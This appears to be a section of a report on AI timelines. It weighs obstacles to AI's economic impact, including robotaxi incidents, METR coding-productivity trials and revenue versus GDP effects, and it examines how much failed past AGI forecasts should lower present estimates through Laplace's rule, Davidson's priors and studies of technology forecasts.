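Rare situations still cause trouble. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. It then paused its freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept operating on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls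 On The Same Day* (November 2026).

Safety is also slow to prove because deaths are rare. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. A company whose cars were exactly that dangerous would still have a 5% chance of driving 250 million miles without a death. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower death rate, a company would therefore need to drive about that far without a death, and Waymo has only recently driven that many miles. Injuries are more common, so there is better evidence about them. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

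Liability can hold back self-driving cars even if they are safer on average than human drivers. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Human drivers cause such injuries too, but each is responsible for one car, whereas Cruise was responsible for its whole fleet. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) cites the resistance to self-driving cars as a case of people defending the status quo against a technology safer than human drivers.

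### Reorganizing work

Companies can take decades to reorganize around a new technology, even when regulators aren't slowing them down. Rinehart (2026) gave a US Senate committee the example of electric power, which American factories began using in the 1890s but didn't use more than steam until around 1920. Factory owners had arranged their machines around one large engine that drove them all through belts. They gained most from electricity when they redesigned the building, and few wanted to do that while the old one still worked.

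Caution in adopting AI can also be sensible. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) argues that the use of AI in safety-critical work lags decades behind its invention. One of its examples is a tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had looked better in testing than it was because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. A hospital that adopted it slowly would have lost little.

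### METR's trial of coding tools

Programming has few of these obstacles, since programmers need no licence and can undo most mistakes. That makes it a good place to check whether AI's ability turns into useful work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by METR with 16 experienced programmers. They worked on large, mature software projects on which they had an average of five years' experience.

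The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. If they could, they chose their own tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models. METR paid them $150 an hour.

| Change in time per task when AI was allowed | |
|---|---|
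| Forecast by economists | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Forecast by the programmers beforehand | 24% shorter |
| Estimate by the programmers afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

In a study by Becker and colleagues, a task that would have taken programmers 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, though the programmers believed afterward that it had taken 80. The 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before. The researchers examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the programmers' familiarity with their own code, which left less for AI to add. They warned that the result did not show that AI was useless in other settings or that later models would fail in this one.

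METR (2026) reported a second trial in February, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. When they could use AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks that they did not want to risk having to do without AI. One said AI could finish some tasks in two hours that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. The programmers' reluctance is some evidence that the tools had become useful, but it doesn't show how useful, since participants in the first trial felt faster with AI when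 they were slower.

Surveys give much larger gains. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent felt three times as fast with AI but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR attributes the gap to people using AI for tasks that were not worth doing before, such as building a dashboard for data they could have read without one. Respondents also recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when the first trial measured a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, but the mismatch is a reason to discount workers' self-reports, including those of AI companies' own staff.

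In November METR avoided the problem of people refusing to work without AI by giving every participant a model. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make one program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up from the choice of model alone. That is a large gain from a few months of progress, though it was measured on one task with a clear score.

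Faster coding can also create work elsewhere. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes data on 22,000 programmers whose individual output kept rising. The time their colleagues spent reviewing code, the bugs per programmer and the number of failures all rose several times faster.

### Revenue and the wider economy

OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion a year in revenue in July 2026, but the effect on the American economy is much harder to see. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026), a former White House economic adviser, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centres had added about 0.3% to GDP, or 0.6% with the rise in share prices that came with it. The effect is small mainly because the United States imports most of the equipment.

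Even that 0.6% is weak evidence about transformative AI, because it comes from spending. A country that builds data centres gets much the same boost whether or not the AI inside them is useful. Transformative AI would have to raise what people and machines can produce, and Furman calls the signs of this "debatable and not large". In July he told 冯 that AI might have added half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Over the same period, American productivity grew by about 2.1% a year, or roughly 14% in total.

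AI's revenue and its effect on productivity are easier to reconcile than they look. Furman's figures imply an American economy of about $34 trillion, so $100 billion in revenue is about 0.3% of it, and some of that revenue comes from abroad. Companies presumably expect AI to be worth at least what they pay for it, but unless customers gain many times what they pay, its effect on productivity so far should be too small to pick out easily.

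That could change quickly. AI companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic grew at that rate for two more years from July 2026, their combined revenue would reach about $2.3 trillion, or 7% of the American economy. So by 2028, either revenue growth will have slowed a great deal or AI's effects will be obvious in national statistics.

Most companies still use AI lightly. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted it by the end of 2025. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed executives, found that adoption was widespread but light and that measured gains were smaller than the gains executives perceived, much as in METR's trial. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found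 small and mixed effects on jobs, with some evidence of an effect on people early in their careers. Carollo, Crane and colleagues think the recent rise in productivity growth mostly predates today's AI.

Furman expects more. He thinks perhaps a tenth of firms have learned to use AI and gained a lot from it, while others are less productive for now because they have hired people to experiment with it. As the rest catch up, he expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for. Output per hour would double in 28 years at 2.5% growth and in about seven at 10%.

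### Could more capable AI avoid the delays?

Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They want researchers to work out how to make trials faster.

Ege Erdil, the Mechanize co-founder who argues for timelines of several decades, puts more weight on what AI still can't do. He has argued that reasoning is easy for machines compared with everyday skills, so feats in mathematics are weak evidence about ordinary work. In 2025 he also argued that each broad new ability had taken an enormous increase in computing power, and that spending cannot keep growing so fast for long after 2030. Nobody has measured how many abilities are missing or how much computing power each would take, so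 his forecast relies on judgement as much as shorter ones do.

People with short timelines reply that radiology software and robotaxis are poor precedents. A tool that does one task forces people to rearrange the rest of the work around it. An AI that could do any remote job would take instructions by email, join a team as a new contractor does, and help with the reorganizing itself. Where old companies were slow, new ones could start with AI staff. This would remove some of the delays but not all of them:

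| Delay | Example | Would AI that can do any remote job avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rare cases | Robotaxis in a construction closure | Mostly, because it would have to handle them to do the job |
| AI does only part of a job | Reading scans | Yes for desk jobs, no for jobs with physical work |
| Reorganizing work | Electric factories | Largely |
| Liability | Cruise's crash | No, because someone must still answer for mistakes |
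| Regulation | Clinical trials | No, though AI could prepare applications faster |

How far this goes depends on how much work can be done remotely. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that 37% of American jobs, which pay 46% of wages, can be done entirely from home. AI that did all of those jobs and no others would fall just short of Karnofsky's threshold for transformative AI, which is half of all wages. It would still be an enormous change, and it could meet his definition another way, by doing the work of scientists.

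The reply is strongest for AI research, because AI companies need nobody's permission to use their own models and have strong reasons to do so. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI help with about 80% of the current speed-up at Anthropic. But faster research inside a laboratory brings forward the date of AGI without bringing forward the date when hospitals and builders finish adapting to it.

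The reply also assumes an AI that doesn't exist yet. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, which is mostly done at a computer, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. If the best models can't yet do such jobs, the small economic effect so far doesn't show that institutions are slow, because AI may simply not be good enough. In that case, nobody yet knows how quickly companies would adopt an AI that was.

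## How much past failures should count against a near date

The failure of past AI forecasts is weaker evidence against near-term AGI than it seems. Forecasters have predicted human-level machines since the 1950s and have been wrong every time, which is why many people doubt that AGI is near.

### Why every past date is a miss

Until AGI exists, everyone who said it would arrive by a date now past was wrong, however good their judgement. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2040, and a thousand well-informed people each guess a year between 2020 and 2060. By 2026, every guess of an earlier year has failed. The same would be true if they had picked years at random, so the failure rate doesn't distinguish informed guesses from random ones.

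In computer chess, too, the record of failed forecasts was longest just before a computer beat the world champion in a match. By the end of 1996, every forecast that this would happen by then had failed, including Simon's for 1967. Deep Blue won its match the following May.

Seventy years without AGI are still evidence, and they count heavily against anyone who gave it a 90% chance by 2000. But having many failed predictions does not make this evidence stronger when they all concern roughly the same event, as the 95 dated predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's database do.

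The record of past forecasts also leans toward early dates. AI Impacts estimated in 2015 that choosing forecasters from an optimistic group moves the median prediction about two decades earlier, and that using volunteered statements instead of surveys moves it by less than one decade. These corrections suit forecasts that looked decades ahead, and it would not be sensible to add 20 years to a forecast based on what a company's next model will do.

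### The chance after seventy years

A better use of the record is to ask how likely success is in the next few years after a long run of failed attempts. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied a version of this question when he asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far.

To apply his method to AGI, assume that every year of research has the same chance of success, but that nobody knows what the chance is. Each failed year makes a low chance more plausible. If the forecaster gave the first year a chance of 1/(1 + *b*), then after *T* failed years the next year's chance is 1/(1 + *b* + *T*). The chance of another failure is therefore (*b* + *T*)/(*b* + *T* + 1) next year, (*b* + *T* + 1)/(*b* + *T* + 2) the year after, and so on. Multiplying these fractions cancels almost everything, and the result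 for the next *n* years is:

chance of success = *n* ÷ (*b* + *T* + *n*)

The number *b* is also the forecaster's original median wait in years. People usually date AI research from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so *T* is now 70. The table gives the chance of AGI within ten years. The last column uses 2000 as the starting year, for people who think earlier computers were too weak for the attempts to mean much.

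| Chance in the first year | *b* | Ten-year chance in 1956 | Ten-year chance now | Now, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 91% | 12% | 27% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 9.2% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 1 in 300 | 299 | 3.2% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Seventy years of failure greatly weaken the forecast of someone who expected quick success but barely change the forecast of someone who expected a long wait. So a person who puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 1% must be getting that figure almost entirely from already believing that AGI was extraordinarily hard, which has to be justified separately from the failures.

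The formula also caps the chance of AGI within ten years at 10/80, or 12.5%, even with *b* at zero and the count starting in 1956. Anyone who thinks AGI is likely that soon therefore needs evidence other than the passing of time.

### Davidson's estimate

Laplace's own rule, which uses the first row of the table, is a bad choice for AGI because it implies that researchers in 1956 had a 91% chance of building it within ten years. The estimate also depends on the unit of time, and rises to 99% if each attempt lasts a month instead of a year.

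Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, tried to fix these problems. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and each year learned only how much effort was going into AI research and that AGI had not arrived. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

Davidson chose the first-year chance by comparing AGI with other ambitious goals. He listed 11 major scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years, and allowed for the failed projects that such a list leaves out. He set an upper limit of about 1 in 130 based on how rarely inventions transform work and society. Well-known mathematical conjectures, which have better data but resemble AGI less, gave a yearly chance of about 1 in 170. He called all these arguments fairly weak and settled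 on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. His best guess of 1 in 300 gave a 4% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036.

He then replaced years with two measures of effort, since a year with many researchers and fast computers should count for more than a year with few researchers and slow ones:

| What counts as one attempt | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% |
| A 1% rise in the total years of work by AI researchers | 8% |
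| A 1% rise in the most computing power used to develop one AI system | 15% |

The estimate doubles in the second row because AI research was growing by about 11% a year, while American research as a whole had grown by 4.3%. The 15% averages an 11% chance if the most expensive training run by 2036 cost $100 million and a 20% chance if it cost $100 billion. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so spending passed the lower figure 13 years before 2036.

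Davidson gave the three measures equal starting weight, reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and reduced the weight of any version under which AGI would probably have arrived already. His overall estimate of the probability of AGI was 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. He also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, because less of the period would remain.

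Oddly, someone who was more hopeful about AGI in 1956 can end up less hopeful now if they allowed for the possibility that it is impossible. Davidson pointed this out in a discussion of his *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*. Suppose a person in 1956 gave 20% to AGI being impossible and otherwise followed Laplace's rule. After 70 years of failure, this person would be about 95% sure that AGI is impossible and would give it a 0.7% chance of arriving in the next ten years. Someone who gave the same 20% but started with a lower first-year chance, 1 in 100, would be only 30% sure that AGI is impossible and would give it a 3.9% chance.

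### Objections to the base rate

Davidson himself makes the most important objection, which is that his method leaves out how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving. Many people would consider this the best evidence available. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. It now probably makes them too low, because the isolated person his method imagines would not know that a single model can write software, translate and prove theorems.

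A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong explanation of Davidson's model, objected that there was never a clear "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could estimate, and called the result useless. Davidson partly answers this by choosing the chance of success and the size of a trial together. For example, he asks how likely success was in the first 50 years, so it makes no difference whether a trial lasts a month or a year. But the reader is right that the result depends on a number nobody can measure. Davidson wrote that reasonable people could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

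Another problem is that the model makes 1957 the most likely year for AGI to arrive, when it could hardly have arrived that early. Davidson tested a version in which AGI requires several separate achievements, which makes early success very unlikely. He kept the chance of success in the first 100 years at about 25%. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. It rose because this version assumes only that at least one achievement is still missing. Someone who knew that many were still missing should give a much lower figure.

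Davidson also conceded that knowing AGI had not arrived by 2021 may have influenced his choice of a first-year chance. If so, he counted the failure twice, and his estimates are too low. His method is much more useful for showing that a low starting estimate is reasonable than for choosing between 3% and 10%.

### How a run of misses changes trust in a method

Whether past failures should count against a new forecast depends on how the forecasters reached their dates. Bayes' rule, which adjusts confidence in a belief according to how well that belief predicted the evidence, shows how much trust each method should lose.

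Suppose two methods each forecast five separate inventions, all of which missed their deadlines. The confident method had given each invention a 60% chance of meeting its deadline, and the cautious method had given each 10%. Before seeing the results, an observer thinks each method's probabilities are equally likely to be right or far too high.

| | Confident method | Cautious method |
|---|---|---|
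| Chance given to each invention | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of five misses if that is right | 1% | 59% |
| True chance if the method is far too hopeful | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of five misses in that case | 59% | 90% |
| Trust in the method before the misses | 50% | 50% |
| Trust in the method afterwards | 2% | 40% |

Two forecasting methods can have the same list of failed predictions, yet those failures may nearly discredit one method and count little against the other, depending on how probable each method said its predictions were. When old forecasts omit those probabilities, we can't tell how much their failures should count against the methods behind them.

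The calculation for the confident method assumes that its five forecasts were about five separate inventions. If all five had been about AGI, the misses would count as only one, and trust in the method would fall to 31% instead of 2%. Simon's predictions for 1967 covered chess, mathematics, music and psychology, so they count more heavily against his method than five forecasts of human-level AI would.

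A third method, such as extending a measured trend, made none of these forecasts. If it shares nothing with the confident method, trust in it should stay at 50%. But suppose there is a 30% chance that the two methods are either both reliable or both unreliable, perhaps because both assume that progress on tests means progress on everything else. Trust in the trend method should then fall to about 36%, which is 30% of 2% plus 70% of 50%.

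People who expect AGI soon can reasonably say that their methods are new, but so could many of their predecessors. Simon's reasoning, Lenat's plan for Cyc and Moravec's comparison with the brain were unrelated, yet all three men expected too much too soon. When unrelated methods fail in the same direction, a shared cause becomes more likely, and the obvious candidate is that people underestimate the work they haven't yet discovered. If the chance of a shared cause is 70%, trust in the trend method falls to 16%.

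The record of AI forecasts therefore counts against new forecasting methods, but how much depends on what they share with the old ones. A forecast of next year's benchmark score has little in common with Simon's predictions, while a claim that a certain score will amount to AGI has much more.

### Forecasts of other technologies

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by studying forecasts of many other technologies, some of which arrived. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions Americans made in those 50 years. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked a panel to grade 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as "very likely" by 2000. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, summarize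 several other studies, including one by Fye and colleagues (2013).

| Forecasts | How people made them | Years ahead | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| American predictions, 1890–1940 | Individual judgement, by experts and others | Various | Under half |
| Kahn and Wiener's list, 1967 | Two futurists' judgement | 33 | About 45% |
| The computing and communication items on that list | Two futurists' judgement | 33 | About 80% |
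| Fye and colleagues' collection | Many published forecasts, by several methods | 1 to 10 | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues' collection | Many published forecasts, by several methods | 11 or more | 14% |
| Scenarios for mental health care, 1981 | Expert panel | 30 | 72% |

Kahn and Wiener's 45% success rate would be respectable for long shots, but it is low for forecasts they presented as near-certain. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concluded that they did mean to express such high confidence, because they put 25 other innovations on a separate "less likely" list with odds of up to five to one in favour. Each item on the main list must therefore have seemed more than 83% likely. The worst predictions included months of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

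Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. A ten-year forecast made in 2000 could be up to three years early or late. This rule gives long forecasts more room for error, but they still did much worse than short ones. Fye and colleagues concluded that long forecasts did worse than random guesses, though Muehlhauser does not find their model of a random guess convincing.

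Other studies are more encouraging. Halal (2013) reported that ten-year forecasts of when technologies would reach 30% adoption were off by an average of three years in one direction and one year in the other. Forecasts with errors that small would count as successes under Fye and colleagues' rule. Kott and Perconti themselves took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a military adventure novel, and had ten senior US Army scientists grade them. They rated the overall accuracy as "quite high".

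Kott and Perconti used a lenient standard, counting a technology as having arrived if any developed country had tested a finished system, put it on sale or used it experimentally. That suits a study of what engineers can build, but it would be a poor guide to whether a technology has changed anything. Wise found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. He also found that experts were no better at predicting their own field than other people.

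We can't use these percentages as the probability that an AGI forecast is right. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found no study of varied forecasts of ten years or more that could show how well such forecasting works. Many old forecasts were too vague to grade. One from 1964 said that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, which is true if "wide" means thousands of people and false if it means billions. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and they had little reason to be accurate because nobody planned to check. Researchers also usually had no simple baseline to compare the forecasts with, so a high score might only mean that the questions were easy.

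Forecasts about information technology have repeatedly turned out differently from forecasts about physical technology. Kahn and Wiener's predictions were far more accurate on computing and communication than in other fields, where half or fewer were right. Kott and Perconti also found a large difference between technologies for handling information and technologies with physical effects. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters were too slow on AI and too fast on hydrogen and carbon capture. This favours forecasts of what AI can do at a computer over forecasts of robots or factories. But Kahn and Wiener's successes were mostly on things like cheap communication and business computers, which depended on steady improvements in hardware, so they don't show that anyone could have predicted when a thinking machine would arrive.

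### The genome and the fusion reactor

Two large scientific programmes show how different the outcomes can be. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the human genetic sequence in 15 years. Its leaders announced completion in April 2003, two years early. The sequence covered only about 92% of the genome, but that met the project's own goal, and another group filled in the rest in 2022.

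Fusion power is the best-known miss, and no power station runs on it yet. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades. In 1976 American planners estimated that the most expensive of several programmes could produce a demonstration reactor by about 1990. The government spent far less than that programme required, so the forecast failed partly because of funding. In December 2022 a US laboratory first got more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but the lasers had used far more energy than the reaction released.

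When the genome project started, biologists could already read DNA and needed to do it faster and more cheaply. In 1955 no one knew how to hold a burning fusion plasma in place. Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between work that needs only time and money and work that needs new ideas fits these two cases well. People with short timelines think AI has become more like the genome project, because larger and better-trained models keep gaining abilities. Sceptics suspect that some missing ability, such as learning on the job over many months, will turn out to need new ideas, as fusion did.

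The formula for repeated failure does not distinguish AI from fusion. Fusion research is about as old as AI research, so someone who started with the same first-year chance for both would now give them about the same chance of success within ten years.

### Recent forecasts that were too slow

The main alternative to counting the old failures is to count the forecasts made since 2021, in which experts and superforecasters mostly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks and in mathematics. These forecasts are in some ways better evidence, because they concern the kind of system that people now expect to become AGI, they include probabilities, and many came from question lists that organizers fixed before anyone knew the answers.

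The surprises have their own selection problem, since forecasts that are too early take longer to fail. They also share one cause, the rapid improvement of large language models, so they count for much less than the same number of independent surprises would.

Recent progress should still raise a low starting estimate a great deal. Under the formula, the odds against AGI in the next *n* years are (*b* + *T*) to *n*. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, they are 169 to 10, or about 17 to 1, so reaching an even chance of AGI by 2036 would take evidence that is about 17 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it does not. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the evidence would have to be about 37 times as likely.

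A factor of 17 is plausible. Within about six years, one family of systems went from writing short passages of text to proving the Riemann hypothesis and doing much of the programming at the companies that build them. Such rapid progress would be unsurprising if AGI were less than ten years away and quite surprising if it were fifty years away. It would be less surprising at twenty years than at fifty, so the right factor may be smaller.

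To justify an even chance of AGI within two years, the evidence would have to be about 85 times more likely if AGI is that near than if it is not. The achievements of 2026 cannot supply most of that factor, because people would also expect them if AGI were five or ten years away. Stronger evidence would have to be something that probably would not have happened yet if AGI were ten years away, such as AI running a research project for months without help.
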